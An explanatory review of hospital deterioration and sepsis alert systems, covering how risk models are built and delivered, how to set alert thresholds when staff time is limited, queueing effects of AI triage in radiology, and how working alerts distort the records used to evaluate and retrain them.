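# AI systems that direct clinicians' attention, and how they fail

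## How hospital software decides which patient is looked at next

Many hospitals run software that uses electronic patient records to estimate each patient's risk of getting worse over the coming hours, and sends a nurse or doctor to those with the highest estimated risk. Most of these systems look for either deterioration or sepsis. Deterioration is a patient's worsening towards intensive care, cardiac arrest or death. Sepsis is organ damage caused by the body's response to an infection, and delay in treating it is dangerous. The software can help or harm patients only by sending staff to one bedside sooner and, perhaps, to another later.

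### Why attention runs short

On an ordinary ward one nurse looks after several patients. In *The association between nurse staffing levels and the timeliness of vital signs*, Redfern, Griffiths and colleagues (2019) studied 32 wards of a large English hospital between 2012 and 2015. Registered nurses worked an average of 4.75 hours per patient per day, or about one nurse for every five patients. The hospital used each patient's last National Early Warning Score (NEWS) to decide how often to check vital signs such as pulse, blood pressure and breathing rate. A patient with a score of 0 was due a check every twelve hours, a patient with a score of 2 at least every six, and sicker patients more often.

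Nurses missed 17% of these checks overall and 44% of those that followed a high score. Part of that gap comes from how Redfern and colleagues defined a missed check. They counted a check as missed once it was overdue by two-thirds of its interval, which is forty minutes for a patient due hourly and eight hours for a patient due twice a day. Even so, measured against the hospital's own schedule, nurses most often missed checks on the sickest patients.

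Nurses also tend to take vital signs in rounds. *Temporal patterns in vital sign recording* describes peaks when staff "do the observations", with long gaps between peaks on some wards. Pan, Dowding and colleagues (2026), in *The Usability of Continuous Monitoring Devices With Deterioration Alerting Systems*, attribute infrequent checks to workload and the number of patients per nurse, and warn that signs of worsening can be missed between checks. Wearable sensors fill some of these gaps but add their own alarms.

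The rapid response team is a group of critical-care staff who come to the ward when a patient may be deteriorating. One team commonly serves a whole hospital. *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* (Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues, 2020) describes how the team's nurses at Duke University Hospital in North Carolina look after patients throughout the building and have to drop one task for a more urgent one. The number of patients these staff can check in a given time is their capacity, and every alert uses some of it.

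### From point scores to learned models

Rules for spotting sick patients are older than the software. In 1992 a conference defined sepsis as a known or suspected infection plus at least two signs of the systemic inflammatory response syndrome (SIRS), which concern temperature, heart rate, breathing rate and white blood cell count. These criteria were too sensitive and not specific enough to identify the infected patients who would do badly, according to *Comparison of qSOFA and SIRS for predicting adverse outcomes of patients*. An international task force therefore redefined sepsis in 2016 as life-threatening organ dysfunction from a dysregulated response to infection. Doctors grade the dysfunction with an organ-failure score, SOFA, and a rise of two points meets the definition. Because SOFA needs laboratory tests, the task force added a quick bedside version, qSOFA. *The Central Role of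 the Inflammatory Response in Understanding the Heterogeneity* lists its three items as an altered mental state, a systolic blood pressure of 100 or less, and at least 22 breaths a minute.

NEWS and its revision, NEWS2, cover deterioration from any cause. A nurse scores each of six vital signs from 0 to 3 based on how far it is from normal, using point values chosen by experts, and adds up the scores. A NEWS2 total of 7 or more calls for an emergency response.

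These simple tools remain the official standard. The Society of Critical Care Medicine's *Surviving Sepsis Campaign Adult Guidelines* (2026) recommend that hospitals screening for sepsis with a single tool use NEWS, NEWS2, MEWS (a similar score) or SIRS rather than qSOFA. None of the five is a machine-learning model. The guidelines also recommend giving antimicrobial drugs ideally within an hour of recognising probable or definite sepsis, though the panel rates the certainty of the evidence for this as very low. The hour starts when sepsis is recognised, and alerts are meant to make that happen sooner.

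A learned model replaces the experts' points with weights fitted to past records. Kaiser Permanente, a health system in California, has one called the Advance Alert Monitor. Its developers fitted it to 649,418 hospital stays, including 19,153 in which the patient deteriorated (Escobar, 2020, *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In Hospital Clinical Deterioration*). It combines vital signs with laboratory results, neurological status, chronic illness and length of stay to estimate the probability of unplanned transfer to intensive care, or death on the ward, within 12 hours.

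Calibration and AUC measure how good such probabilities are. A model is well calibrated if its stated risks match observed frequencies, so about 20% of patients given a 20% risk should have the event. The AUC is the chance that a random patient who has the event scores above a random patient who doesn't. The Kaiser model's AUC is 0.82. A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other. For example, doubling every risk stated by a well-calibrated model would leave its AUC unchanged but make its calibration poor.

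Learned models can also account for change over time. A patient who always breathes fast scores high on NEWS2 at every check. *A High-Precision Time-Varying Survival Model for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration* (Joshi, Wood and colleagues, 2026) describes a model built for a hospital in Wigan, England. The model adds laboratory tests, age and frailty, along with lows, highs and trends over the previous 12 hours. The paper compares it with NEWS2 on sensitivity (the share of patients with the condition whom a system flags) and positive predictive value (the share of flagged patients who have or develop the condition).

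In a live test on 2,625 patients, the model's top ("red") alert had a positive predictive value of 60%, against 16% for NEWS2 at 7 or more. Much of that difference comes from the red alert's higher threshold, as it caught only 14% of deteriorations while NEWS2 caught 38%. The comparison is fairer at roughly equal sensitivity, where the model's positive predictive value was still about twice as high. Its lower ("amber") alert had a sensitivity of 20% and a positive predictive value of 45%, against 18% and 23% for NEWS2 at 9 or more, based on 86 events. When Joshi and colleagues extended the period to September 2025, the positive predictive value was 39% for the red alert and 29% for the amber alert. They call the performance consistent, which is true of the model's lead over NEWS2, but the positive predictive values themselves fell considerably.

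Some models use data on what staff do as well as measurements of the patient's body. *The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support* (Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues, 2021) describes a system whose inputs include how often nurses record vital signs and write notes, and which medicines they withhold. Nurses check more often when they are worried, so the model's score partly reflects their worry. Duke's sepsis model likewise includes antibiotics already given and lactate tests already done. Such inputs improve prediction, but a score may be high because somebody is already paying attention to the patient.

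### From the chart to the bedside

Duke's newer deterioration system, which the Duke Institute for Health Innovation described in April 2026, went live in May 2025. For a patient on a step-down unit at Duke Raleigh Hospital, for example, the software pulls new data from the record every 20 minutes and recalculates the patient's risk of deterioration over the next 12 hours. If the risk reaches the threshold for flagging a patient, the system pages a rounding nurse, who visits patients of concern across several units. The page includes the record number, the bed and the time of the calculation, with the message that the patient "is at HIGH risk of deterioration in the next 12 hours". It doesn't include a percentage or a reason, although Duke plans to add some clinical context.

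The nurse reviews the chart and briefly assesses the patient at the bedside. If the patient is deteriorating, she calls a rapid response and confers with the attending physician. If she is only concerned, she tells the physician on first call and the bedside nurse. In both cases she writes a note and adds the patient to her rounding list for the next 24 hours.

After each page, the system sends nothing more about that patient for six hours. With help from nurses at its main hospital, Duke lengthened this pause from four hours to spare them repeated pages. As a result, if a patient looks well at the bedside but worsens two hours later, the system does not send a second page during the pause.

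A fresh score can also rest on old data. If nobody has charted anything since the morning, a score recalculated every 20 minutes still uses the morning's numbers. Joshi and colleagues fill such gaps by carrying the last observation forward. For tests that staff seldom order, they fill in a normal value, reasoning that doctors order these tests when they suspect something. This is sensible on average, but it means that the model's inputs for a patient nobody has examined can closely resemble those for a patient who is well.

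Hospitals choose the threshold in different ways. Kaiser Permanente set it at an 8% risk within 12 hours, which produces one new alert a day for every 35 patients and a sensitivity of 49%. CONCERN's designers fixed the share of patients in each risk band. Developers at Duke Regional Hospital intend to set the levels partly by how much work the responding nurses can handle. Their system has been running silently, computing scores and alerts without showing them to staff. It logged 119 notifications in the first three months of 2026, and the team is comparing these with intensive care transfers, deaths and other events before launch.

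### Ways of delivering an alert

An alert is a message a system sends when a patient's score crosses a set level. The same score can reach staff in several forms, and Amusa, Okunola and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows*, found pop-ups to be the most common. A pop-up is an interruptive alert, which the user must dismiss before going on. Khan and Schnipper (2026), in *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support*, interviewed 22 people at a Boston hospital, 15 of them clinicians who receive such alerts. The clinicians seldom found sepsis pop-ups accurate or informative. They also thought an alert for something as serious as sepsis should be sensitive, even if that meant false positives. The sample is small and largely hand-picked (an email to about 444 clinicians brought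 four acceptances), so the study identifies complaints but gives little evidence of how common they are.

CONCERN uses a passive alert, which does not interrupt anyone and helps only if somebody looks at the patient list. The icon beside each patient's name is red for the 2–3% of patients at highest risk, yellow for the next 20–25%, green for the rest, and grey until the patient has 12 hours of data. Double-clicking it shows the contributing factors and a 72-hour trend.

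A worklist gathers the patients who need review in one place. Amusa and colleagues describe one for hospital pharmacists that continually re-ranks patients by their risk of harm from drugs. Sepsis Watch, Duke's system for the emergency department, sorts patients into lists for triage, monitoring and treatment, with black cards for those who already meet sepsis criteria and red cards for those at high risk. Rapid response nurses watch the lists on a tablet or phone and call the emergency physicians about every patient with a black or red card. An early version let nurses hide a patient for 12 hours, but the designers removed that option.

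Other hospitals send the message straight to a response team. Duke does this with its pages, and RWJBarnabas Health in New Jersey does it with the commercial Epic Deterioration Index. The index recalculates risk every 15 minutes, according to NJBIZ's *RWJBarnabas AI study links early warnings to lower mortality*.

At Kaiser Permanente, specially trained nurses at a remote site receive the alerts and review the charts. They then contact the rapid response nurse on the ward, who assesses the patient and calls the physician. Ward staff never see the scores, which Escobar explains is meant to limit alert fatigue. The arrangement is expensive because, besides the remote reviewers, each hospital has response nurses on duty around the clock with no regular patients. The remote nurses can discard false alerts, but they receive no prompt about a patient whom the model has scored too low.

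### A thousand patients

The same arithmetic applies to all of these designs. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 patients will deteriorate, close to the 2–3% that Joshi and colleagues saw in their recent cohorts. The system correctly flags 80% of these patients and wrongly flags 10% of the others.

| | Will deteriorate | Will not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 16 | 98 | 114 |
| Unflagged | 4 | 882 | 886 |
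| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The positive predictive value is 16 out of 114, or 14%, so a nurse who answers every alert sees about six patients who won't deteriorate for each one who will. Flagged patients have a 14% risk of deteriorating, compared with 2% for patients overall, so the number of false alerts doesn't mean the model is bad. False alerts outnumber true ones because 49 times as many patients stay stable as deteriorate.

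The table counts patients, but staff can receive several notifications about the same patient. Duke University Hospital's system sent 3,966 notifications about 1,437 hospital stays in about its first eleven months, or nearly three per stay. At that rate, the 114 flagged patients would generate more than 300 notifications.

Of the 886 unflagged patients, 882 (99.5%) are safe. That percentage is high mostly because the event is rare; 98% of the patients were safe before anyone computed a score. If the sensitivity were halved to 40% and the number of false alerts stayed the same, the system would miss 12 patients instead of 4, yet 98.7% of the unflagged patients would still be safe. A hospital that judged its system by this percentage would hardly notice that the number of missed patients had tripled.

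### What can go wrong

Besides taking up time, the 98 false alerts can cause alarm fatigue, a slower or weaker response to alarms after exposure to many that needed no action. In an illustrative scene from the editorial *Deciding with the machine* (Limongi, 2026), a nurse gets her third sepsis alert of the night for a patient who seems stable to her, and clicks it away by reflex.

In Limongi's other scene, a novice notices that a patient is subtly worse but puts off telling anyone because the system has flagged nothing. This is automation bias, which means giving too much weight to an automated system's output, either by acting on a wrong alert or by failing to act when there is no alert. This bias endangers the four missed patients in the table.

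Crowding out occurs when a system directs shared staff time to some patients and others lose care as a result. It can happen even when the alert is correct and nobody makes a mistake, because a nurse who spends twenty minutes with a flagged patient has twenty fewer minutes for others. Escobar acknowledges that attention to flagged patients could harm the rest, and says that limited resources allowed a check only of deaths and length of stay among patients without alerts and those admitted directly to intensive care. Neither measure would show delayed pain relief or a late set of vital signs.

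Patient records can also make a correct alert look false. Suppose a nurse reaches one of the 16 correctly flagged patients in time and the patient recovers on the ward. The chart then shows an alert followed by no transfer to intensive care and no death, just as it would after a false alert. An analyst working from the chart would count the alert as a mistake, and a model retrained on many such charts would give similar patients lower scores.

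## Theory: where to set an alert when staff time is limited

To set an alert threshold, a hospital has to decide how high a patient's risk must be to justify sending someone to check on them. In decision theory, the answer is simple when staff have time to spare, but otherwise it depends on what they would be doing instead.

### When staff have time to spare

Let B be the net benefit of checking a patient who needs it, and C the cost of checking one who doesn't, both in the same unit. For a patient whose risk is p, a check brings B with probability p and costs C with probability 1 − p. It is worth making if

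p × B > (1 − p) × C, which rearranges to p > C / (C + B).

The best threshold depends only on the ratio of B to C. A hospital willing to make nine needless checks for each needed one has B = 9C and should alert above a risk of 10%. Kaiser Permanente's threshold of 8% would suit a hospital willing to make 11.5 needless checks for each needed one.

B is hard to estimate because it is the difference that the check makes. If the ward nurse has already noticed the patient, or no treatment can help, B is close to zero even when the risk is high. Risk models estimate p but not B, so the hospital has to set B itself, and it usually has to assume the same value for every patient.

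The rule also requires calibrated risk estimates. If a model's estimates are double the true risk for every patient, a 10% threshold sends staff to patients whose true risk is as low as 5%. Among patients right at the threshold, staff make 19 needless checks for each needed one. *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a 2026 review of risk models in heart surgery, warns that a poorly calibrated model will generally bring less benefit than its ability to rank patients suggests.

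Decision-curve analysis uses the same reasoning to score a model. *Preparing for the bedside*, which applies it to postpartum depression, gives the formula:

net benefit = true positives / n − (false positives / n) × P / (1 − P)

In this formula, n is the number of patients and P is the threshold probability. At the threshold implied by C and B, P / (1 − P) equals C / B, so the formula counts each false alert as C / B of a true one. The earlier example had 1,000 patients, with 16 true alerts and 98 false ones. At P = 10%, each false alert counts for a ninth of a true one, so the net benefit is 16 − 98/9, or 5.1 per 1,000 patients. This is equivalent to finding about five deteriorating patients with no false alerts. Checking nobody scores 0, and checking everybody scores 20 − 980/9, or −89.

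Suppose the hospital gives more weight to avoiding needless checks and sets P at 20%. The same alerts now score 16 − 98/4, or −8.5, so the hospital would do better without them. Their score is zero at P = 14%, which is their positive predictive value. An analyst drawing a full decision curve would move the alert threshold with P, so that the system flags fewer patients as P rises, and would plot the scores alongside those for checking everybody and checking nobody.

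*Developing a practical machine learning model to predict post implantation syndrome* (2026) reports the net benefit of a model that predicts a complication of aneurysm repair. At a threshold of 20%, the model's net benefit was 6.7 per 100 patients in one test set and 5.9 in another, compared with −4.0 for treating everybody.

### When staff are already busy

In the simple rule, C is the nurse's time and the patient's disturbed sleep. Once the nurse has no free time, a new check also displaces another one. Call the expected value of the displaced check V. A needless check now costs C + V, and a needed check brings only B − V. Putting these into the rule gives a threshold of

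(C + V) / (C + B).

With B = 9 and C = 1, the threshold was 10%. If the displaced patient had a 20% risk, V is 0.2 × 9 − 0.8 × 1 = 1, and the threshold rises to 2/10, or 20%, which is the displaced patient's own risk. When staff are fully occupied, then, the ratio of B to C no longer affects the decision, and they do best by checking the patients at highest risk until their time runs out. *Beyond predictive metrics* describes a simulation of readmission prevention in which the provider takes the highest-risk patients each day up to a capacity limit, so the cut-off changes with the day's patients.

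An ordinary decision curve assumes that staff act on every alert. Singh, Shah and Vickers therefore calculate a "realized net benefit" in *Assessing the net benefit of machine learning models*, which counts only the patients for whom there is capacity. One of their examples is a model for intensive care admission in a hospital with three free beds. If staff in the 1,000-patient example could make only 57 of the 114 checks and chose among the alerts at random, they would reach 8 of the 16 true positives. The net benefit at P = 10% would then fall from 5.1 to about 2.6. The fall would be smaller if they checked the highest-scoring patients first.

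### Alerts that compete with other calls

Real staff ignore some alerts, and they check many patients whom no software has flagged. Chan, Han and colleagues (2026) model both facts in *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions*. In their model, staff can check M of N patients. An unflagged patient comes up for a check with a baseline probability p₀, perhaps because a colleague asks. An alert raises that probability by a lift, Δ. If more than M patients come up, staff choose among them at random.

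Each patient has a value between 0 and 1, which for a yes-or-no outcome such as sepsis is the probability of having it. The aim is to make the total value of the checked patients as large as possible. If the system flags a share f of patients, about N × (p₀ + Δf) come up for a check, and their average value is

(p₀ × average value of all patients + Δ × f × average value of flagged patients) / (p₀ + Δf).

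Chan and colleagues illustrate this with 100 people whose values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and whom the algorithm ranks perfectly. The baseline probability is 10%, and an alert raises it to 60%. The formula gives these results:

| Share flagged | People who come up | Average value | Total value, 10 slots | Total value, 40 slots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 10 | 0.50 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Top 20% | 20 | 0.70 | 7.0 | 14.0 |
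| Top 30% | 25 | 0.71 | 7.1 | 17.8 |
| Top 40% | 30 | 0.70 | 7.0 | 21.0 |
| Top 60% | 40 | 0.65 | 6.5 | 26.0 |
| Everybody | 60 | 0.50 | 5.0 | 20.0 |

With 40 slots, it is best to flag the top 60%, which fills every slot. Flagging only the top 40% leaves ten slots empty and loses about a fifth of the value. With 10 slots, flagging the top 30% is best, but only slightly better than flagging the top 40% (7.1 against 7.0). Anything from 20% to 60% does tolerably well. The largest losses are at the extremes, since flagging everybody achieves no more than flagging nobody.

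In the 10-slot case, flagging the top 30% fills the slots with better patients, on average, than flagging nobody. Ten people come up unprompted, so a manager who flags just enough people to fill the slots would flag nobody and end up with ten average patients. Flagging the top 30% puts 18 high-value people in the random draw with seven unprompted ones.

Chan and colleagues prove that the best threshold is always the lower of the capacity-matching threshold, which flags just enough patients to fill the slots, and the score-optimal threshold, which gives the highest average value per check. Flagging another patient can only help while slots are empty, but once they are full, it helps only if checking that patient is worth more than checking the average patient competing for a slot. In the example, another flag stops helping at a value of 0.71, so the exact optimum is to flag the top 29%. The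 proof treats the number of patients flagged as fixed at its average, which is a good approximation for large groups, but a small ward will have some shifts with empty slots and others with too many alerts.

The assumption that staff choose randomly among alerts matters most. It is plausible for a nurse who has received two of Duke's pages, because the pages give no percentages. If staff always took the highest scores first, low-risk calls could no longer crowd out high-risk ones, and the best policy would be to flag everybody and work down the list. In simulations that mixed random choice with taking the highest scores first, the two-threshold rule stayed close to the best policy over a wide range.

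The main model also gives every patient the same baseline probability of getting attention without an alert, whereas nurses check more often on patients who worry them. When Chan and colleagues let sicker groups get this attention more often, crowding out weakened and the best threshold rose. The model leaves out alarm fatigue, so an alert has the same effect whether staff get five a shift or fifty. This probably makes flagging many patients look better than it is.

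### A simulation with sepsis records

Chan and colleagues studied how much the threshold could matter in practice, using records of 85,160 encounters at eight NewYork-Presbyterian hospitals. The hospitals' alerts used the SIRS criteria, and managers were considering a commercial sepsis score from Epic, which supplies their records software. A physician assistant responds to the alerts and typically covers 200 patients per shift. The researchers repeatedly drew 200 patients from the records, applied different thresholds, and counted how many of the patients who developed sepsis within eight hours would be checked during the shift. They varied the number of checks the assistant could make from 10 to 100.

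Two fixed thresholds, flagging the top 20% and the top 40% of scores, lost up to 40% of the best threshold's value. When capacity limits the number of checks, making up a 40% loss would take about 67% more staff time. With few slots, the best policy was far stricter than either fixed threshold. For the Epic model, it flagged the top 8%, or 16 of 200 patients. With 100 slots, the same rule would flag 160.

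When staff time is limited, a more sensitive alert can lead staff to find fewer patients with sepsis. Chan and colleagues report that flagging the top 20% catches 66% of sepsis cases and flagging the top 40% catches 78%. If staff had 20 slots, by the paper's formula they would reach about 21% of the cases with the stricter alert and 16% with the looser one, because the additional alerts are mostly for patients without sepsis, who compete for the same slots.

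These percentages depend on guesses about behaviour. The 10% baseline and the 60% chance of a check after an alert came from consulting a clinical collaborator at the hospital, not from measurement. In the 100-person example with 10 slots, a baseline of 5% would lower the best share from 29% to 23%, and a baseline of 20% would raise it to 35%. The exercise changed no patient's care, and its simulated staff behave exactly as the theory assumes, so it estimates the loss from a poor threshold if the theory is right. The absolute numbers are also small. The reported rates imply that roughly 2% of the sampled patients developed sepsis within eight hours, or about four per shift, so a loss of 40% probably means one patient or fewer.

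### Choosing between models

The same simulation compared the Epic model, which had an AUC of 0.826, with a model the researchers trained using XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees. The XGBoost model had a lower AUC, 0.806, but with 10 to 30 slots and each model at its own best threshold, it reached 13% more sepsis cases on average and up to 23% more. Chan and colleagues don't recommend the XGBoost model for clinical use and include it only to show that a model with a lower AUC can reach more cases.

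The models' ranking can reverse because the AUC in effect averages a model's sensitivity over every share of patients a hospital could flag, from none to all. A hospital following the two-threshold rule would use only some of those settings. With the Epic model, it would never flag fewer than the top 8%, however few slots it had, so the model's performance at stricter thresholds is irrelevant. Chan and colleagues propose an Operational AUC instead. For each capacity the hospital expects, the analyst finds the best threshold and works out the share of true cases that would get a check, then averages those shares across the capacities. In the simulation, this measure correctly identified XGBoost as the better model for low capacity. However, it needs the baseline probability and the lift as inputs, so a wrong guess about staff behaviour could lead the hospital to choose the wrong model.

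In *Partial VOROS*, Ratigan, Heuton and colleagues (2026) develop another measure that accounts for staff capacity. They start from the ROC curve, which plots a model's sensitivity against its false positive rate at every threshold. They draw two limits on it: the lowest positive predictive value staff will tolerate and the largest number of alerts they can handle. Only thresholds that satisfy both are worth considering.

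Ratigan and colleagues cite a survey in which South Korean critical care physicians gave the lowest positive predictive value they would accept; the median was 28.5%. At that minimum, a system that finds 16 of the 20 deteriorating patients among the 1,000 in the earlier example could raise at most 40 false alerts. The system in the example raises 98, so it would not meet the minimum. A limit of 50 alerts in total would allow only 34 false ones. If staff could handle fewer than 20 alerts, even a model that flagged exactly the 20 deteriorating patients would exceed the limit.

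The measure shows how much of the permitted region belongs to classifiers that would cost more than the one under test, given the relative costs of a miss and a false alert. Averaging it over a range of cost ratios gives the Partial VOROS (partial volume over the ROC surface). This requires no estimate of how often staff obey alerts, but Ratigan and colleagues count every alert as using capacity and assume that unflagged patients need only standard care. That assumption leaves out the competition from unprompted calls that is central to Chan and colleagues' model.

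### Reordering moves the waiting around

These models treat a patient who misses a slot as a lost opportunity, but often the patient just waits longer, and we can use queueing theory to calculate how much longer. Suppose a nurse gets 10 calls an hour, arriving at random, and each visit takes five minutes on average. If she answers calls in order of arrival, patients wait 25 minutes on average even though she is free a sixth of the time, because calls bunch together and some visits run long.

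When a system flags some of the calls, the nurse finishes her current visit and then takes flagged patients first. *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices* (Mastrianni, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) gives formulas for this kind of queue. With the usual assumption that visit lengths vary exponentially, the time left on the current visit averages 4.2 minutes, counting times when the nurse is free as zero. Dividing this by the share of her time not spent on flagged visits gives the average wait for flagged patients. Dividing that wait by the share of her time that is free, one sixth, gives the average wait for everyone else.

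| Calls flagged | Wait if flagged | Wait if unflagged | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 25 min | 25 min |
| 10% | 4.5 min | 27.3 min | 25 min |
| 40% | 6.3 min | 37.5 min | 25 min |

Flagging doesn't change the average wait, because the nurse does the same work in a different order. When the system flags one call in ten, flagged patients wait over 20 minutes less than they would without flagging, and the others wait 2.3 minutes more. When it flags four in ten, flagged patients wait slightly longer than they do at one in ten, and the others wait 12.5 minutes more than they would without flagging.

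An urgent patient whom the model misses waits with the unflagged patients. To calculate the average wait of all urgent patients, Thompson, Levine and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of wait-time-saving effectiveness of triage algorithms*, multiply the sensitivity (the share of urgent patients flagged) by the wait for flagged patients, then add the share missed times the wait for unflagged patients. Suppose that flagging 10% of calls catches 80% of urgent patients and flagging 40% catches 95%. Flagging 40% instead of 10% cuts the urgent patients' average wait from 9.1 to 7.8 minutes. It misses fewer urgent patients, but those it misses wait 37.5 minutes instead of 27.3, compared with 25 minutes if there were no system.

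### Evidence from radiology

Researchers have studied these effects most closely in radiology, where AI triage software moves suspicious scans to the front of a radiologist's worklist. Thompson, Levine and colleagues at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) simulated a clinic with one radiologist who was busy 80% of the time. They found that the software would save patients with the target disease about 36 minutes of an average 40-minute wait. In a quiet clinic it would save only a few minutes, because waits are already short. It would save no time if it flagged either none of the scans or all of them.

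*Impact of AI-Triage on Radiologist Report Turnaround Time* (Thompson, Fergus and colleagues, 2025) compared this theory with records from a Chicago hospital that had introduced triage for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. During working hours, the average time from scan to report for patients with a clot fell from 68.9 to 46.7 minutes, a reduction of 22 minutes (95% confidence interval 6 to 39). On nights and weekends, when scans arrived more slowly, the reduction was 3 minutes and could easily have been due to chance. The queueing model had predicted reductions of 30 minutes during working hours and 2 minutes on nights and weekends.

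That is a good match, but it depends on assuming that three radiologists were reading. The department put the number at three or four, and with four the predicted saving in working hours is close to zero. The study also compares one period with a later one and excludes about a third of the scans because their recorded times were impossible. It gives stronger support to the idea that triage helps most when a department is busy than to any particular number of minutes saved.

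Using AI to prioritize scans can shorten the average wait for a report but lengthen the longest waits. *Smart chest X-ray worklist prioritization using artificial intelligence* (Baltruschat, Steinmeister and colleagues, 2020) simulated 11,000 days of chest X-rays at a Hamburg hospital. AI ordering cut the average time to a report for a collapsed lung from 80 to 36 minutes. The longest time rose from 890 to 1,178 minutes, because scans that the AI wrongly passed as normal went to the back of the list. A more sensitive setting, which missed only 5% of collapsed lungs, raised the longest time to 1,293 minutes, because the scans it did miss waited behind more false alerts.

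Baltruschat and colleagues then moved any scan to the front once it had waited beyond a set time. The longest time fell to 979 minutes, and the average rose only from 36 to 39 minutes. The maximum is an unreliable statistic because it depends on one scan among tens of thousands, but the same approach makes sense for wards. A fixed schedule of vital signs works in a similar way, since somebody eventually looks at a patient with a low score if nurses keep to the schedule. Redfern and colleagues found that nurses' ability to do so was limited.

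Some urgent patients go unflagged because the software isn't designed to detect their condition. Mastrianni and colleagues, also at the FDA, simulated a queue of brain scans with a device that flags blocked large arteries, a cause of stroke. No device flagged subdural haemorrhage, a bleed between the brain and the skull. At the device's most helpful setting, patients with a bleed waited up to 15 minutes longer. With more false alerts, their delay grew to about 50 minutes.

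The time saved for each patient with a blocked artery was always greater than the delay for each patient with a bleed. But the simulated queue held about four patients with a bleed for every one with a blocked artery, so at the loosest settings the delays added up to more time than the device saved. A sepsis alert could similarly delay care for a ward patient with internal bleeding.

### When an alert adds work

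A radiologist has to read every scan eventually, so triage only changes the order, but an alert on a hospital ward often creates a visit that nobody had planned. In the nurse's queue, one extra visit an hour raises calls from 10 to 11 an hour and the average wait from 25 to 55 minutes. She would still see flagged patients quickly, so almost all of that increase would fall on the others. Alerts don't have this effect if they replace visits she would have made anyway or prevent a longer emergency later.

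Adding capacity has an equally strong effect in the other direction. If the nurse could answer 13 calls an hour instead of 12, the average wait would fall to about 15 minutes. Sridharan, Png and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times*, tested software that both ordered chest X-rays by urgency and drafted the reports. Eight radiologists in Singapore took a median of 32 seconds per X-ray with the software and two minutes without it. Turnaround improved in every urgency class, including normal X-rays, which reordering alone would have delayed. The radiologists always read the X-rays without the software first, then reread them with it a few weeks later, so familiarity may account for some of the speed.

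Hospitals can also adjust staffing to the predicted risk instead of fitting the alert threshold to the staff they have. *From Clinical Risk Prediction to Operational Decisions* (Yang, Feelders and Siebes, 2026) adds up the individual risks of intensive care patients to forecast how many nurses a unit will need, with a margin for uncertainty. It tests this in simulations based on past patients, in which the unit could call in more nurses at two hours' notice. Planning with the margin cut the shortage of nurses by 28% compared with planning for the expected number alone, and raised staffing costs by 18%.

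## Theory and simulation: how alerts change the records used to judge them

To set a threshold or choose between models, a hospital needs to know how often each model is right, which it usually works out from patient records. Once an alert goes live, those records show how patients fared while nurses and doctors were responding to it, rather than under ordinary care as before. A model's measured accuracy can then fall because the alert is helping patients, or rise because of what staff order in response.

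### How a working alert makes its model look worse

Suppose a model flags 100 of 1,000 patients. If nobody responded to the flags, 40 of the 100 would deteriorate, along with 10 of the 900 unflagged patients. The model's positive predictive value is 40%, and its sensitivity is 80%, because it flags 40 of the 50 patients who deteriorate.

The hospital then turns the alert on, and treatment prevents half of the 40 deteriorations. Only 20 of the 100 flagged patients now deteriorate, so the measured positive predictive value is 20%. Of the 30 patients who deteriorate in total, 20 were flagged, so the measured sensitivity is 67%. Both measures have worsened, even though the model gives every patient the same score as before and 20 fewer people deteriorate. If treatment prevented all 40 deteriorations, both measures would be zero.

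Lenert, Matheny and Walsh named the problem in the title of a 2019 paper, *Prognostic models will be victims of their own success, unless...*. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues warn in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (2025) that models that prompt the most effective treatment may have the lowest measured accuracy, and that clinicians may then stop trusting and using them.

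Alerts can also make a model look poorly calibrated. If the model gave each of the 100 flagged patients a 40% risk, it would now seem to overstate their risk by a factor of two. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, prove that if a model is well calibrated on old records and stays so once doctors use it to choose treatments, it has made no difference to outcomes. Either the treatments stayed the same, or they changed only for patients whom the treatment neither helps nor harms. The proof assumes that nothing else changes. In a real hospital, a rise in patients' underlying risk could offset the benefit of an alert and leave the model looking well calibrated.

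### Retraining on the altered records

When a model's accuracy falls, developers often retrain it on recent records. Suppose the 100 flagged patients all had fast breathing and low blood pressure. Only 20% of them deteriorated after the alert went live, so the retrained model estimates the risk for such patients at 20%, although their risk without treatment is still 40%. If the hospital's alert threshold is 30%, it stops flagging them, and 40 of every 100 deteriorate, as they did before the alert. Retraining on those records raises the estimate above 30%, and the alerts resume.

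Repeated retraining can also settle on a stable but unhelpful score. In *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022) imagine a person whose risk is 50% without treatment and 10% with it. Doctors treat this person more intensively when the score is higher. The score could settle at 30%, prompting a milder treatment that leaves the true risk at 30%, so the prediction would be accurate even though the patient was undertreated.

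Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2023), in *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models*, used records of 130,000 intensive care admissions in New York and Boston to simulate the effects of retraining. Their preprint, *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools* (2022), gives the details. They divided the Boston admissions into ten periods, trained a model to predict death on one period, and simulated its use in the next. For a fixed share of the deaths that the model correctly predicted, they changed the recorded outcome to survival. Then they retrained the model and repeated the process. They reset the threshold each time to keep sensitivity at 90%, so much of the decline in performance appears as lower specificity, the share of survivors whom the model does not flag.

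When the simulated alerts prevented 5% of correctly predicted deaths, specificity fell from 60% to 48% on average across all the retrainings. It fell to 41% when the alerts prevented half of those deaths. In one retraining at the 5% level, specificity fell from 44% to 27%, so the model would flag 73% of survivors instead of 56%. The averages are a better guide, because the 60% average suggests that this retraining came from a period in which the model did badly even without the alerts' effects.

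Prevented deaths may not explain all of the loss. The simulation also changed 1% of correctly predicted survivals into deaths, to represent neglect by staff who trust the model too much. If about one patient in ten died, this would alter roughly as many records as preventing 5% of predicted deaths. However, Vaid and colleagues say that retraining impairs a model even with little or no neglect.

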